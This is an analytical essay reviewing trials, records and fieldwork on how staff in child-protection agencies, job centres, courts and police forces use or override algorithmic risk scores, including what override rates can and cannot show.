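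These assumptions strongly favour the tool, because if its extra visits help children and cancelling visits harms no one, it can't do worse than the staff alone. Even so, average harm was slightly lower when staff used the score than it would have been under the tool alone, provided a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. The true benefit of a visit is very probably smaller than that, because one standard deviation is about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who didn't. If some of the cancelled visits had protected children, the tool alone would have done worse than the calculation shows.

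That makes synergy plausible, but the difference between the two lines is well within the margin of error. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". The tool was also a weak comparison, because it had no information about why anyone had called. Hardly anyone would propose letting that model decide which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills show that there is room for a better one. If investigators had visited the 30 percent of children who later came to the most harm, and a visit reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, the results would have been better than those of the staff who had the score. No real algorithm could rank children that well, but one that used the content of the call might get closer than this one did.

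A second calculation is more useful to agencies because it concerns a rule like Allegheny's, which makes investigation the default for the highest scores. In the Colorado control group, children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. Requiring investigations in those cases might well have helped. When teams could see the score, the figure for similar children was only about 0.1 (p = 0.07). Those teams had already found, without being compelled, most of the children a compulsory rule would have caught, so the rule would mostly have added visits to families that didn't need one.

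The same exercise suggests that letting the tool decide would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff chose on their own. The calculations showed no further reduction in harm to children in those families.

### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Chance determined whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the standard case records when they decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The study found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities.

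Some of the fall in later reports could come directly from the extra foster placements rather than from less maltreatment. A child in foster care lives with different adults, so the neighbours and teachers who used to worry about the parents may have less to report. The Colorado results are a further reason for caution about this measure. Repeat reports there fell by only about 5 percent, a change that could easily be chance, even though harm measured in hospitals went down. Reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools and similar sources rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was statistically clear. Grimon and Mills conclude that repeat reports are a noisy measure of how children are doing.

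The increase in placements also makes the tool harder to evaluate later. LehighValleyNews.com reported in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* that the county's score predicts whether a child will enter out-of-home care within a year. The county's director of human services put the chance at roughly 1 percent for children in the lowest band and 38 percent for those in the highest. If high scores lead to more placements, some of the tool's predictions will come true because staff acted on them.

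The Northampton supervisors' authority depended on where the score entered the process. CSDA (2021), the New Zealand research centre that also built both Colorado tools, announced at the start that supervisors would still use their professional judgement to make the final screening decisions. The local news report describes a more complicated process during a trial run, which it does not identify as the randomised trial. Screeners did not see the score. When a screener decided to close a report, a supervisor ran the file through the tool, and if the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor could let the report be closed without reading it.

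Under that arrangement a person still made every decision to close a case, but the tool determined which of those decisions got a second look. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the supervisor kept formal authority over low-scoring files but gave up real authority. This could be a sensible way to save time, but a screener's mistake about a family with a thin record would go unnoticed, and the tool has the least information about those families.

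### Douglas County and Dane County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a similar trial in Douglas County, Colorado. As in the other Colorado trial, teams of caseworkers made the decisions, and the tool came from the same developers. According to Grimon and Mills, however, the Douglas County trial found only a small reduction in the time teams spent talking and some change in how often they investigated. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, call its effects unexpectedly modest.

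The Douglas trial was too small, and too disrupted by the pandemic, to show whether children were safer. Even the larger Colorado trial had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in the number of children removed from home, because removal is so rare. A null result from a weaker study is therefore nearly uninformative. The randomised trial in Douglas does not support what Brodsky (2026) writes in *Recognize*, a report urging agencies to adopt these tools, which is that evaluations in several Colorado counties, including Douglas, found improvements in child safety.

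The Douglas trial's design also blurred the comparison, because it randomised which teams saw scores rather than which families had them. A family that was reported again could therefore move from one condition to the other. If half the teams saw scores, a family with three reports would have a seven in eight chance of reaching at least one team that did. Many families in the "no score" group would then have had some exposure to the score, which would make any effect on their children look smaller.

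The results may also differ because of when teams saw the score. Douglas County's teams saw it only after making a preliminary decision, which a high score then almost never changed. In the other county, the team saw it after hearing about the call but before beginning to deliberate. If the score helps by shaping the discussion, asking people for their own judgement first may mean it arrives too late to be useful. Nobody has tested this directly, though the timing would be easy to randomise.

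In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and his co-authors studied what happened when a judge received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, while deciding how to handle people awaiting trial. Eiermann and colleagues cite it among studies in which such tools had uneven, modest or statistically insignificant effects.

The trial can't show whether the judge's status explains this because, as Grimon and Mills note, it evaluated only one judge. However many cases it covered, they show only how that judge responded to one score. Eiermann and colleagues point out that judges are better paid than most public servants and have more privileges to protect them. A judge used to having the last word may see little reason to change a decision to fit a score. But someone so secure should have less to fear from being seen to take advice, which by Almog's reasoning would make them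 readier to use it.

### Authority, private knowledge and groups

People kept the formal decision in all of these trials, but how far their decisions moved towards the score varied. In Northampton, the extra services and placements went to the children with the highest scores. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, the teams' choices did not shift towards high scores at all. Both trials reported better results, each on its own measure, so they don't support the view that staff should generally follow a score more closely, or that good staff avoid relying on it.

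The difference may be partly due to what the staff knew. The Colorado teams had just heard a full account of the call, which the tool did not have. The agency had deliberately limited the tool's information, partly to remind workers that their own diligence and expertise mattered. Grimon and Mills think this limit may have been essential to the tool's success. In Northampton, according to a local news story, the software used data from the report as well as the county's records, and a supervisor reviewing a file had not spoken to the caller. A supervisor in that position has less to add, so it would make sense for her to follow the score more closely. This is a guess based on two counties, though it agrees with the laboratory finding that people add more when they have information the AI lacks.

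Deciding in groups may be another factor. Teams can pool what their members know, and a member who changes her mind because of the score does so among colleagues who have seen it too. But Douglas County also used teams and saw little change, so teams alone are not enough. In the larger Colorado trial, the reduction in harm did not clearly depend on team size. Some gaps between groups of children narrowed more when larger teams used the tool, but the county did not assign team sizes at random.

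The trials randomised only whether people could see a score, not organisational culture or the division of authority. The unnamed Colorado county did much of what an agency that respects its workers' expertise might do. It chose a tool designed around needs its workers had expressed, explained what went into the score, trained them on its blind spots and did not penalise anyone who ignored it. But the same workers decided the control cases, under the same managers, so the way the county treated its workers can't explain the difference between the two groups of cases. The score might still have helped less, or not at all, if the county had treated them differently.

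Workers' authority is easier to randomise than an agency's culture. A county that already shows scores for a random set of families could also pick some high-scoring reports at random and require a written reason before a team closes them, leaving teams free to close the rest. Grimon and Mills's calculation predicts that this requirement would add visits and protect few extra children. It might protect many more in an agency where staff pay less attention to the score.

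## Records of systems in daily use

Most agencies never run a trial, but their software usually keeps a log. For each case, the log records the score, the recommendation, the decision staff made and, if someone links the log to later records, what happened to the family. Logs cover many more decisions than any trial, and staff made those decisions under ordinary working pressure. But no log records what would have happened if staff had decided differently.

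Suppose a supervisor overrides an algorithm's recommendation to investigate and closes a report with a score of 19. If nobody reports the family again, the override looks right, but an investigator might have found a child in danger. If the supervisor sends an investigator instead and a judge later removes the child, the recommendation looks right, although the visit helped bring about the removal.

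Allegheny County used the first version of its child welfare screening tool from August 2016 to November 2018. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that this version combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care if staff screened the report in, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again if staff screened it out. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. Neither model could be trained on what would have happened to the same children under the opposite decision.

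### Allegheny County's default

In that first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more made investigation the default, though a supervisor could override it. A score of 20 from the other model did not trigger the default. The default applied to more than a quarter of the children whose reports the county could choose to close.

The rule has since become more complex. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe a high-risk notice that replaces the number on the screen when a score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. In November 2018 the county added a low-risk notice, which recommends closing the report. Since October 2019 it has covered reports with no score above 12 and no child aged 6 or younger. Staff need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report, but not to investigate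 a low-risk one. The rule therefore makes it easier to override the tool to investigate a family than to close a report, which suits an agency that fears missing a child in danger more than investigating a family needlessly.

### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault gave some staff the wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, such as earlier contact with the agency. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether staff would notice. They compared the score staff saw with the score the model should have produced, which they recalculated afterwards. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those on which staff had no choice.

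Staff screened in 66 percent of the reports that defaulted to investigation, but only 57 percent of those where the default was a mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. Later results supported their choices fairly well. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

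These figures are encouraging, but staff still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken default. Outside the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. A score counts as "wrong" here if the model would not have produced it with the right inputs, and it may sometimes have been closer to the truth about the family than the corrected score.

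Staff who ignored the tool completely would also have seemed to resist its errors. To check for this, De-Arteaga and colleagues compare decisions before and after the launch. The overall share of reports that staff screened in stayed at about 45 percent, but it rose from 58 to 71 percent for reports whose correct score called for screening in by default. Staff therefore seem to have changed which families they investigated.

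In the same data, however, staff after the launch screened in these high-risk families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. That makes it hard to see why displaying scores raised the rate at all. Having a score may have drawn staff's attention to other information about the family, as Grimon and Mills think happened in Colorado. Or something else may have changed in the office that month, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a new policy or a different mix of calls.

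Staff were well placed to spot a mistake. They had heard the call, could open the family's correct records in the county's system, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. That question matters more now that the tool is ten years old and many screeners have presumably never worked without it.

### Did staff correct the tool, or the tool correct staff?

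Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny staff using the tool with the tool alone and found that staff reduced the racial disparity the tool would have produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff before they had it and found that the tool reduced the disparity staff had produced. Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons.

The tool never made decisions on its own, so Cheng and colleagues compared staff's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whose report scored 15 or more. They first estimated the gap between Black and white children at 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 under staff's decisions. The county then told them that their data contained errors, including some in children's ID numbers, and sent a new set. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities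 in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the figures with the new data, which allow all three comparisons.

| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (imagined) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

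The imagined policy is a somewhat unfair test of the tool. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff made. In the new data it leads to many more, covering about 59 percent of Black and white children, compared with 47 percent for staff. It also has the second-largest racial gap of all the cut-offs from 10 to 20. But in the original data, staff decisions had a smaller gap than the tool's at each of these cut-offs.

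That doesn't mean staff were correcting the tool family by family. In the original data, they closed reports on about 31 percent of Black children and 35 percent of white children with scores of 15 or more. Among those with lower scores, they screened in about 45 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children. In both score ranges, staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black families, perhaps partly because those families had higher scores within each range.

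The gap narrowed anyway because the tool put many more Black children above the cut-off, and staff often departed from the score regardless of a child's race. Random departures would have had a similar effect. If staff had closed a random third of the high-scoring reports and investigated a random 40 percent of the others, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5. Some workers told the researchers that they adjusted for biases in the tool, but the size of the gap can't show how well they did it.

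These records also cannot show whether the tool or staff were more accurate. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as right if the child entered foster care within two years or if someone reported the family again within two months, and a closed report as right if neither happened. By this measure, the tool was right 51.0 percent of the time and staff 46.5 percent in the original data, but in the new data the tool was right 48.4 percent of the time and staff 50.4 percent. Where the tool and staff disagreed, the researchers also had to judge the tool by what happened after staff had done the opposite. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures support a conclusion either way.

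Rittenhouse and colleagues analyzed 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool was launched, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the launch, the gap fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar characteristics and risk scores, it fell by about 3.1 points, or 48 percent. The reduction was largest for scores of 18 to 20, at 6 points, or 65 percent of the earlier gap. Using reports that the county must always investigate as a comparison group, the researchers also estimated that the racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, though this estimate was less certain.

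This is a much larger improvement than the change from 7.8 to 7.1 points in Stapleton and colleagues' data, but one study counted by report and the other by child, and they covered different years. Rittenhouse and colleagues' annual figures are also less consistent than their main result suggests. The gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, except among the highest scores, where the reduction lasted. Reports with those scores most often come under the default, so the default seems to have reduced the gap more than the displayed score did.

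A smaller gap could still leave children worse off, for example if staff stopped investigating Black families who needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted the closed reports that were followed by a child's removal within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports about white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of reports about Black children. Whether the default also caused needless visits depends on how "needless" is defined. Among reports with the highest scores, more investigations ended without a removal than before, but fewer ended with the allegation unsubstantiated.

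Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they helped to build the tool and still work with the county. Regardless of their involvement, the before-and-after design is open to question because anything else that changed for Black and white families around 2016 could affect the result. However, to explain the pattern, such a change would have to have mainly affected families with the highest scores.

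### The county's own reviews

The county still uses the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes a score that supports professional judgement without replacing it. It also describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts court-ordered removal, and children can suffer harm without being removed.

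The county has commissioned several reviews. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) examined how the agency introduced the tool, and a Stanford University team evaluated its effects twice. The second evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), staff became less likely to investigate low-risk families and much more likely to investigate high-risk ones. Repeat reports fell after the change, while they rose among families whom the county must always investigate.

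These later results are harder to attribute to the tool because the pandemic covered about a year of the 17 months. The agency also became 20 percent less likely to open a case after an investigation. The likelihood fell almost as much where staff had no choice about investigating, so the summary attributes the drop to other policies.

The county's summary overstates the evidence on race. It reports that the racial gap in investigations fell by 32 percent and the gap in removals by 100 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The full evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), concludes that racial differences in outcomes generally narrowed but did not disappear. The county's research website also says the tool cut the gap in investigations of the highest-risk families by 83 percent, but the published paper by Rittenhouse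 and colleagues gives 65 percent. An agency deciding whether to copy Allegheny should use the published figure.

### Poland's job centres

Staff at Polish job centres could override their software but rarely did, whereas staff in Allegheny often overrode theirs. Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish software placed unemployed people in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and each item of information earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. The total determined the profile. According to HIIG, 2 percent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

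Clerks could change the profile, so on paper the software only advised them. They made few changes, but agreement with the software is a poor explanation for this, because many job centres were unhappy with it. *Poland*, a report from the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, cites the government's own evaluation, in which 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The evaluation does not prove that clerks disagreed with individual results, since a centre could think a profile accurate and still find it useless.

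Clerks may have lacked the time to object, or feared having to defend a change. They also had little basis for objecting. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that unknown experts set the selection rules, which the authorities kept secret. A clerk who doesn't know why someone received profile III will struggle to explain why profile II would be better. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, another study of the system, notes that people often treat such tools as neutral technical devices, which gives staff less reason to question them.

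The log could also have missed some disagreement. HIIG notes that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. A clerk could influence the points, and perhaps the profile, by choosing one answer over another. The log would show that the clerk accepted the result, although the clerk had in effect decided it. If an agency makes overrides difficult, its clerks may do this more often, which would make its records less reliable.

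The mistakes mattered to people assigned the third profile because, according to AlgorithmWatch, it reduced their chances of getting help in practice. AlgorithmWatch also reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to receive this profile. Many unemployed people filed complaints.

The government withdrew the system in 2019 after a legal challenge, not as a direct result of the complaints or the clerks' experience. In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees. The main argument was the formal one that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The tribunal agreed that the system broke data-protection standards. The case did not require anyone to establish whether the profiles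 were accurate or why clerks so seldom changed them.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges have much more standing than job-centre clerks, and in Virginia they openly departed from a risk tool. The state gives judges a risk assessment for some people convicted of nonviolent crimes, to help identify those who could safely avoid prison. Judges may disregard it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people at higher risk and shorter ones to people at lower risk, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

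Part of the reason was how judges treated young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. Judges therefore often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Many of these departures look like errors when measured against reoffending, but they may have been right, since a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk.

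Other judges' overrides are harder to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A count of overrides would not distinguish leniency towards the young from harshness towards Black defendants.

### What an override rate can mean

The measured override rate depends on the counting method and the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that Allegheny's staff overrode the default in 34 percent of the reports that displayed it, or 29 percent of those that should have displayed it. Cheng and colleagues put the rate at 21 percent, but they counted children instead of reports, included some later months and used data that the county later corrected. After the correction, the share of all children whom staff screened in was about ten points lower, so 21 percent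 may well be too low. Someone comparing two agencies could easily mistake a difference in counting for a difference in staff behavior.

The agreement rate also doesn't show whether scores changed decisions. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, the rate would have been about the same whether or not teams could see the score, although children did better when teams could see it. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and seldom changed a decision to match a score, but did not find that caseworkers resisted the tool on principle. Many of the matches between Douglas County caseworkers' decisions and the scores must have been coincidences.

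The override rate also does not distinguish corrective overrides from harmful ones. Two offices could each override 20 of 100 recommendations, one mostly rightly and the other mostly wrongly, and a manager who set a target rate would give both the same instruction.

Further data could at least narrow down the explanations.

| Possible explanation | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Low rate: staff agree with the tool | Their own judgements, recorded before they see the score |
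| Low rate: staff lack time to object | Time spent on each case, and whether overrides fall when the queue is long |
| Low rate: staff fear blame | Anonymous surveys, and whether overrides rise when managers cannot see who made them |
| Low rate: staff adjust the inputs instead | Edits to answers before the final score, and independent checks of a sample of files |
| High rate: staff know something the tool lacks | Specific written reasons, reviewed by experienced colleagues who have not seen the score |
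| High rate: staff are prejudiced | Override rates by race and income among families with similar scores and allegations |
| High rate: staff have a different goal | Their reasons, compared with what the law asks them to decide |
| High rate: the tool is faulty | Scores recalculated from correct inputs, as in Allegheny |

Several explanations can be true in the same office, and some of the data can mislead, because workers who must justify an override will learn which reasons managers accept. If staff must write reasons only for overrides, the agency also doesn't learn why they agreed with the algorithm in other cases. It would learn more by asking for a one-sentence explanation in a random sample of all cases.

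These records don't show what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. An agency could investigate a small random sample of the reports it would otherwise close, which would show what its staff are missing, though some of the visits would be unnecessary. Randomly choosing high-risk families to leave uninvestigated would be much harder to justify.

Allegheny's default offers a way to study the effects of investigating families. Families with a highest score of 17 should be very similar to families with an 18, but the default applies only to the second group. If staff investigate many more of the families at 18, any difference in what later happens to the children in the two groups is probably due to the extra investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention research in progress on children at this threshold. It could show whether investigation helps families with scores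 near the threshold, but not whether it would help families with a score of 5.

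## Fieldwork: how agencies treat workers' expertise

Researchers can learn from a log that staff rarely override a tool, but they usually have to visit the office to find out why. The police in Berlin and Amsterdam both developed software that maps where crime is more likely, but the two forces used it very differently. For *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (2021), Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels interviewed staff at several levels of both forces and read their policy documents.

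### The cage and the colleague

Berlin's system, KrimPro, divides the city into 4,500 squares, each 400 metres across, and estimates each square's burglary risk daily. A square marked as high-risk keeps that label for three days. According to Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a French-language summary of the study, local departments received the results as colour-coded PDF maps. Their staff had no training in using the maps, saw the system as a black box and felt strong pressure to follow its advice.

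Management seems to have applied that pressure. In a master's thesis on the same force, Lorenz (2019) found that Berlin used rewards and the chain of command to get officers to use the advice. The thesis describes a type of organisation that coordinates skilled work by giving people automated advice instead of training them to a common standard, which may explain why Berlin offered local staff so little training. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, also found that KrimPro shaped officers' professional assessments and centralised control over police work. These studies have authors in common and cover the same city, so they don't independently confirm each other.

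Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System colours areas yellow, orange or red for a slight, moderate or large increase in risk, and users can choose which crimes to display. Most of the force never sees it. Intelligence specialists consult it when they prepare weekly reports and daily briefings, and the force expects them to add their own knowledge. Managers want people to use the system and monitor how they use it but, unlike in Berlin, don't check whether they comply with the predictions. Most interviewees found the system helpful, although a minority of the specialists thought it added nothing.

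Meijer and colleagues call Berlin's arrangement an "algorithmic cage", in which the system strengthens managers' existing control, and Amsterdam's an "algorithmic colleague", in which it strengthens professional judgement. Officers in both cities made the final decision about where to go, but Amsterdam's specialists had much more influence over what the force did with a prediction.

Two cases cannot show that culture caused this difference. Meijer and colleagues chose the forces because their technology was similar and their organisations were not, so almost anything about the organisations could explain the contrast. For example, Amsterdam had specialists whose job was to interpret the maps. The software also differed, which matters because a specialist can filter an interactive map but not a PDF. The study relied on interviews and documents, so it can't show which city prevented more burglaries.

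"Colleague" may also be too strong a word for what happened in the Netherlands. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, followed intelligence officers at a Dutch police department for 31 months while it introduced the same system. The officers had to translate the predictions for police managers. At first they passed the predictions on unchanged, without much success. Then they tried to work out why the system had marked a particular area, but couldn't. In the end they replaced the predictions with their own judgement, so the managers were getting very little from the algorithm.

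Comparing agencies within one country removes some of the differences between Berlin and Amsterdam. In *Street-level bureaucrats under new managerialism*, which isn't about algorithms, Jacobsson, Wallinder and Seing studied caseworkers at two large Swedish agencies, one handling sickness benefits and the other employment services. Both agencies had been through drastic changes in management, and neither required its caseworkers to share a professional training. Yet employment caseworkers focused on what happened to their clients, and benefit caseworkers on the agency's output. Jacobsson and colleagues attribute this difference to agency culture, meaning settled norms for how staff deal with colleagues, clients and managers.

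But the jobs also differed. A benefit caseworker mainly decides whether someone qualifies, while an employment caseworker has dozens of ways to help. The Swedish study makes it more believable that culture affects how people use discretion, but it has the same weakness as the police comparison.

### What Allegheny's workers knew

Kawakami's team visited Allegheny County's child-protection hotline about five years after the county introduced its screening tool. Over two visits, they spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls and two supervisors make 14 decisions. Seven of the calls led to a recommendation made with the tool. At least four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

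Kawakami and colleagues found that workers looked for the causes behind a family's record. In one case, a screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have "started a new life". In another, the score was low, but the workers sent an investigator because the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about that relative.

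Supervisors had similar doubts about scores in truancy cases. A 15-year-old who skips school can get a high score because of the family's past contact with public services, which may be unrelated to the truancy.

These look like broken-leg cases. The visiting relative is a convincing example, but the parent's new life is a weaker one, because an old conviction may still help predict risk and workers can easily misjudge whether a parent has reformed. Kawakami and colleagues recorded the workers' reasons but did not follow the families, so nobody knows how often those reasons were good.

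Some of the disagreements were about what to assess rather than about facts. The workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the score predicts removal from home within two years. Several workers saw no place for a long-range forecast in their decision. Others thought it could complement their own view but didn't know how to combine the two. In a 2018 interview, a deputy director of the department said that getting screeners to trust the score was "a process". But more trust would not settle whether a hotline should investigate a family because of what might happen within two years.

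### Learning the tool by experiment

The county had shown workers how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall being told which data it used or how much each item counted. One screener asked the researchers whether they knew. The county had deliberately withheld this information from workers to prevent manipulation.

So the workers experimented. They bet informally on what a score would be before it appeared. They discussed surprising scores across their open-plan office, although the procedure assigns only one screener and one supervisor to a case. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's history changed the score.

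The workers were right about much of what affects the score. Earlier reports raise it, and so does having a very young child in the family. But many also believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, when additional children lower it. One supervisor thought public-assistance records were among the main influences on the score, though the county had removed welfare records from the model in November 2018. A screener told the researchers that the current allegation made no difference, then added allegations to an existing case and saw the score rise.

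Another supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. There may have been a simple explanation, but workers didn't have one, and experiences like this convinced some of them that the tool was unreliable.

Not telling staff how the score is calculated also makes them more likely to double-count a family's earlier reports. The secrecy didn't fully prevent manipulation, either. One participant who believed that the type of allegation affected the score avoided entering too many allegations when that might raise it unfairly. Staff also had little to manipulate, because most of the data came automatically from county records. One screener told the researchers that she would pay more attention to the score if she understood where it came from.

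### Pressure to agree

Workers could override the high-risk rule, but many doubted they could do it often. They knew the analytics team met monthly to discuss overrides. Nobody had told them how many were acceptable, yet in some months they sensed they had gone over an unspoken limit. Some therefore went along with a high score against their own judgement. One supervisor described going through such cases with screeners who saw no danger to the child, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

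As a result, the families went through an investigation that the worker considered unnecessary, and other staff had extra work. Caseworkers sometimes complained to a supervisor about having to investigate these reports. The decision was awkward to explain to them because they don't see the score.

Almog's experiment found the reverse, that image concerns made people reluctant to follow an AI. An agency could have both problems if colleagues admire independence and managers reward agreement.

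The override form was also supposed to let supervisors report mistakes in the score. They found it tedious and seldom heard back. When they did, the reply usually explained why the score was correct, and some found the tone dismissive or even hostile. Several stopped reporting mistakes. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they had fewer critical discussions about the tool than they used to, and thought they also disagreed with it less.

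That last remark affects how to interpret the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues found frequent overrides in the tool's first 17 months, before most of this frustration had built up. If overrides later became rarer, a manager might conclude that staff had come to trust the tool, when some had stopped objecting.

The interviews give only the workers' side, because the researchers did not interview the analytics team. That team may have held its meetings to learn from overrides, and some of the scores that workers complained about were presumably right. Workers had also asked for an explanation of the score, and the county had added types of allegation to the model because workers wanted it to. But workers have little reason to keep writing complaints if they never see one lead to anything.

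### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, were free to ignore the algorithm's score, and they mostly did. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, beginning soon after the county introduced the tool, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Only some of the teams could see the score, because the county was running a randomised trial at the time.

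Reports took about 12 minutes on average. The team looked up the family's history, read the report and deliberated for about three minutes before anyone opened the score. All the caseworkers had completed a compulsory three-hour training session, but some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't understand what the scores meant.

When a very high or very low score matched their decision, teams acknowledged the score and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its decision.

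Scores in the middle frustrated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", though it means a higher predicted risk than 55 percent of referrals in the Denver area. The screen showed the predicted percentage of children placed outside the home at each score. A team could have decided what percentage justified an investigation, but no team in these transcripts discussed the percentages.

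When a score contradicted their decision, teams looked for flaws in the score. Sometimes they thought it gave too much weight to the past, as when they closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier problems. Sometimes they blamed a single factor for the score, usually alcohol. They also pointed to circumstances the tool could not account for, such as a child staying with a new step-parent when the records mainly concerned a biological parent.

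A surprising score could matter little. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, and a colleague revealed that the score was 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the caseworker decided to "stick with 8".

A high score changed the outcome in only two cases, both times by prompting the team to look again at evidence it already had. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided to close it. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. The other report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case. The team had planned to close the new report, but a score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, and they messaged the colleagues handling the open case so that a single investigation could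 cover both.

### Expertise or self-confirmation?

Much of what the teams said about the tool was true. It didn't use the current report, so it could miss a recent divorce or a fresh injury. Teams also sometimes appeared to disagree with the tool when they didn't. They justified four closures by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor. State rules allowed staff to handle a new concern within an existing assessment, so closing the report didn't necessarily mean that they thought the child was at low risk.

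But the teams raised these criticisms only when they disliked the score. If the tool has little data on families without a history, a low score for such a family should not reassure anyone, including a team that has just decided to close the report. A careful expert would raise that objection even when the score supported her decision.

Caseworkers could also use these criticisms to dismiss almost any score, attributing a high one to a long history and a low one to a short history. Some of the criticisms were mistaken; for example, caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but this tool didn't use them. They also had no way to check their theory about alcohol.

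The transcripts therefore contain both expertise and self-confirmation, and the study can't show which mattered more because it did not follow the children. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions, which they take as further evidence that scores seldom changed minds. The transcripts are better evidence of this, because the statistical estimate is too imprecise to add much. Within its margin of error, a score ten points higher could cut the odds of an investigation by more than 60 percent or raise them by almost 80 percent.

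These findings may not describe how the county works today. The recordings date from the tool's first months, the caseworkers knew researchers were watching, and the county has since updated the tool and changed how its teams meet.

Douglas County complicates the claim that respect for expertise makes these partnerships work. Its staff decided first, could disregard the score, and had more training than Allegheny's seem to have had, and they didn't seem to see the tool as a threat. The county avoided the resentment found in Allegheny, but its caseworkers benefited little from the tool, and the trial there found only modest effects.

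### Two tools in one agency

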